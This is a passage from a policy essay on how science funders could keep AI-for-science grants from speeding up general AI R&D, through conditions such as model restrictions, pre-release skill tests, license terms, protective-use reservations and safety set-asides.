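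Some of the proposals in IFP's collection would be easy for funders to steer, and others would be difficult. The peptide database would help almost nobody outside biology. Another proposal would have AI rewrite widely used software to remove security flaws. Its goal is protective, but it would fund progress in automated programming.

Choosing additional projects does not solve this problem by itself. If a project's benefit to science is P × a × b, where a is the additional share and b is the share of the additional research that helps science, the ratio of spillover to benefit is r/b, because a cancels out. Funding a project adds both benefit and spillover if the project would not otherwise have gone ahead, and neither if it would have. The exception is a project in which only the science is additional. For example, a grant that pays for a commercial agent to search for treatments for a neglected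 disease may add only science, because the agent already exists and no company was going to study the disease.

Funders can therefore realistically steer work on data, laboratories and specialized models. Steering work on general agents is much harder, but companies are already building those agents, so a funder loses less by not funding them.

### Conditions a funder could set

Not every funder wants to avoid spillovers. The bulletin describes Schmidt Sciences' wider AI portfolio as focused more on beneficial AI and speeding up capabilities than on safety. A funder that does object can attach conditions to its funding, but these differ a good deal in how burdensome they are and what they prevent.

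The simplest rule is to fund only specialized models. This blocks the most direct route to AI R&D but doesn't stop the model's builders from moving to an AI company, as John Jumper did. The drawback for science is that a specialized model cannot read across fields and propose, as Robin did, that a glaucoma drug might treat another eye disease. A better version of the rule would let scientists use existing general agents but not build new ones with the grant. Most of the early Genesis projects would satisfy the simple rule, but the Energy Department did not choose them for that reason.

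Paying for data and laboratories instead of agents probably slows science the least, and may even help it, since companies rarely pay for public data. Funders already do this through the Protein Data Bank and the National Science Foundation's remotely programmable laboratories. Under this rule, grants don't produce general tools, but companies could still train general models on the results, much as Periodic Labs trains on its own experiments. A funder can reduce this risk by choosing measurements that would do little to improve a model outside their field, such as which peptides kill bacteria.

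Tests of AI R&D skill before release would help with agents that a funder does decide to support. The useful comparison is with the commercial model underneath:

added skill = score of the funded agent − score of the underlying model

An agent may score well only because it runs on a strong model that everyone can already use. Testing how much skill the agent adds to that model could be fairly cheap. A hundred five-minute training runs like those in the AutoScientists experiments would take less than nine hours on one chip, though the agents' use of language models adds to the cost. If the agent adds a lot of skill, the funder could delay releasing its code or limit access to it.

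A test of AI R&D skill is useful only if the grant agreement says what happens after a high score. Even then, it doesn't stop people or companies from leaving with the knowledge. Open Philanthropy paid for a comparable set of tests in biology, and AI developers have used them on new models before release. No program from Genesis to ARIA's AI Scientist call is known to have made a test of AI R&D skill a condition of funding.

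Access and license terms could stop a company from using funded data or software to train general models. The terms would have to bind anyone who later acquires the technology. Otherwise, they would no longer apply after a transfer like that of FutureHouse's agents to Edison. Neither Genesis nor ARIA's AI Scientist call is known to impose such terms.

Such terms can hinder science. Strict ones would have kept AlphaFold's rivals from building on public protein data, and the Human Genome Project kept its data open to prevent private control. Restrictions make the most sense for new data that is both sensitive and useful to general AI, such as large collections of well-tested scientific software, and are close to useless for anything already online.

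A more radical condition is to remove knowledge of machine learning from an agent's training data, which in principle would make the agent worse at AI R&D without making it worse at chemistry. Hubinger's STEM AI proposal was similar, but it would have removed information about people. However, most funded agents run on commercial models, and a science funder cannot change what those models learned. Much of modern biology also consists of writing machine-learning programs, so the agent would become worse at tasks like those AutoScientists did for drug discovery.

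None of the research agents described here was trained this way, but a university could try it on a small scale. Researchers could train one copy of Ai2's smallest Olmicro model with machine-learning papers and one without, then compare how well the two do chemistry and AI R&D. A model that small may be too weak to do either task well, so the result might not apply to a useful agent.

A funder could instead require that protective uses come first. IFP's essay suggests this works better in some fields than others. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same AI as attackers and deploy it quickly. In biology, an engineered virus could spread faster than new vaccines or air-cleaning lamps, so Fist and colleagues also want companies that make DNA to screen orders and check customers. Operation Warp Speed is a precedent for putting a protective technology first. ARIA's Safeguarded AI program now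 plans to start with firewalls for power and water systems.

This condition blocks none of the routes to AI R&D permanently, but a temporary limit may be enough. Suppose a grant produces a general agent L months before a company would have released an equivalent one, and the funder reserves it for vaccines and other protective work for the first h months. The grant then speeds up AI R&D for only

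max(0, L − h)

months. With a lead of eight months and a six-month reservation, two months remain. With an eight-month reservation, nothing remains, because AI engineers could by then buy an equivalent agent anyway. The cost is that other scientists also wait, and the reservation fails if the team publishes its methods early or someone copies the code. No science funder seems to have tried it, perhaps because universities and investors both want quick releases.

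Funders could also set aside part of every program's budget for safety. The Human Genome Project spent about 5% of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions, and that research helped bring about rules against genetic discrimination in health insurance. Five percent of Genesis would be about $83 million a year. Setting this money aside would not reduce the spillovers, but it would help alignment research keep up.

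*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) analyzes the related choice of how an AI company divides its computing among customers, capability research and safety research. Shifting computing to safety research delays new capabilities if it comes from capability research, but not if it comes from customers. An early shift from customers to safety cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one simulation and from 25% to 14% in another. The starting figures are assumptions, so the results describe the model's behavior rather than predict real risks. A public supercomputer resembles the customers' share because using some of it for alignment research would take nothing from the companies' capability research.

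Gan also finds that little is lost by committing computing to safety before anyone knows which methods will work, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. A set-aside would therefore need the same scrutiny as the science grants. Research on detecting hidden flaws in a model would probably pass, but funders should apply the same AI R&D test to a general agent meant to automate alignment research as to one meant to cure disease.
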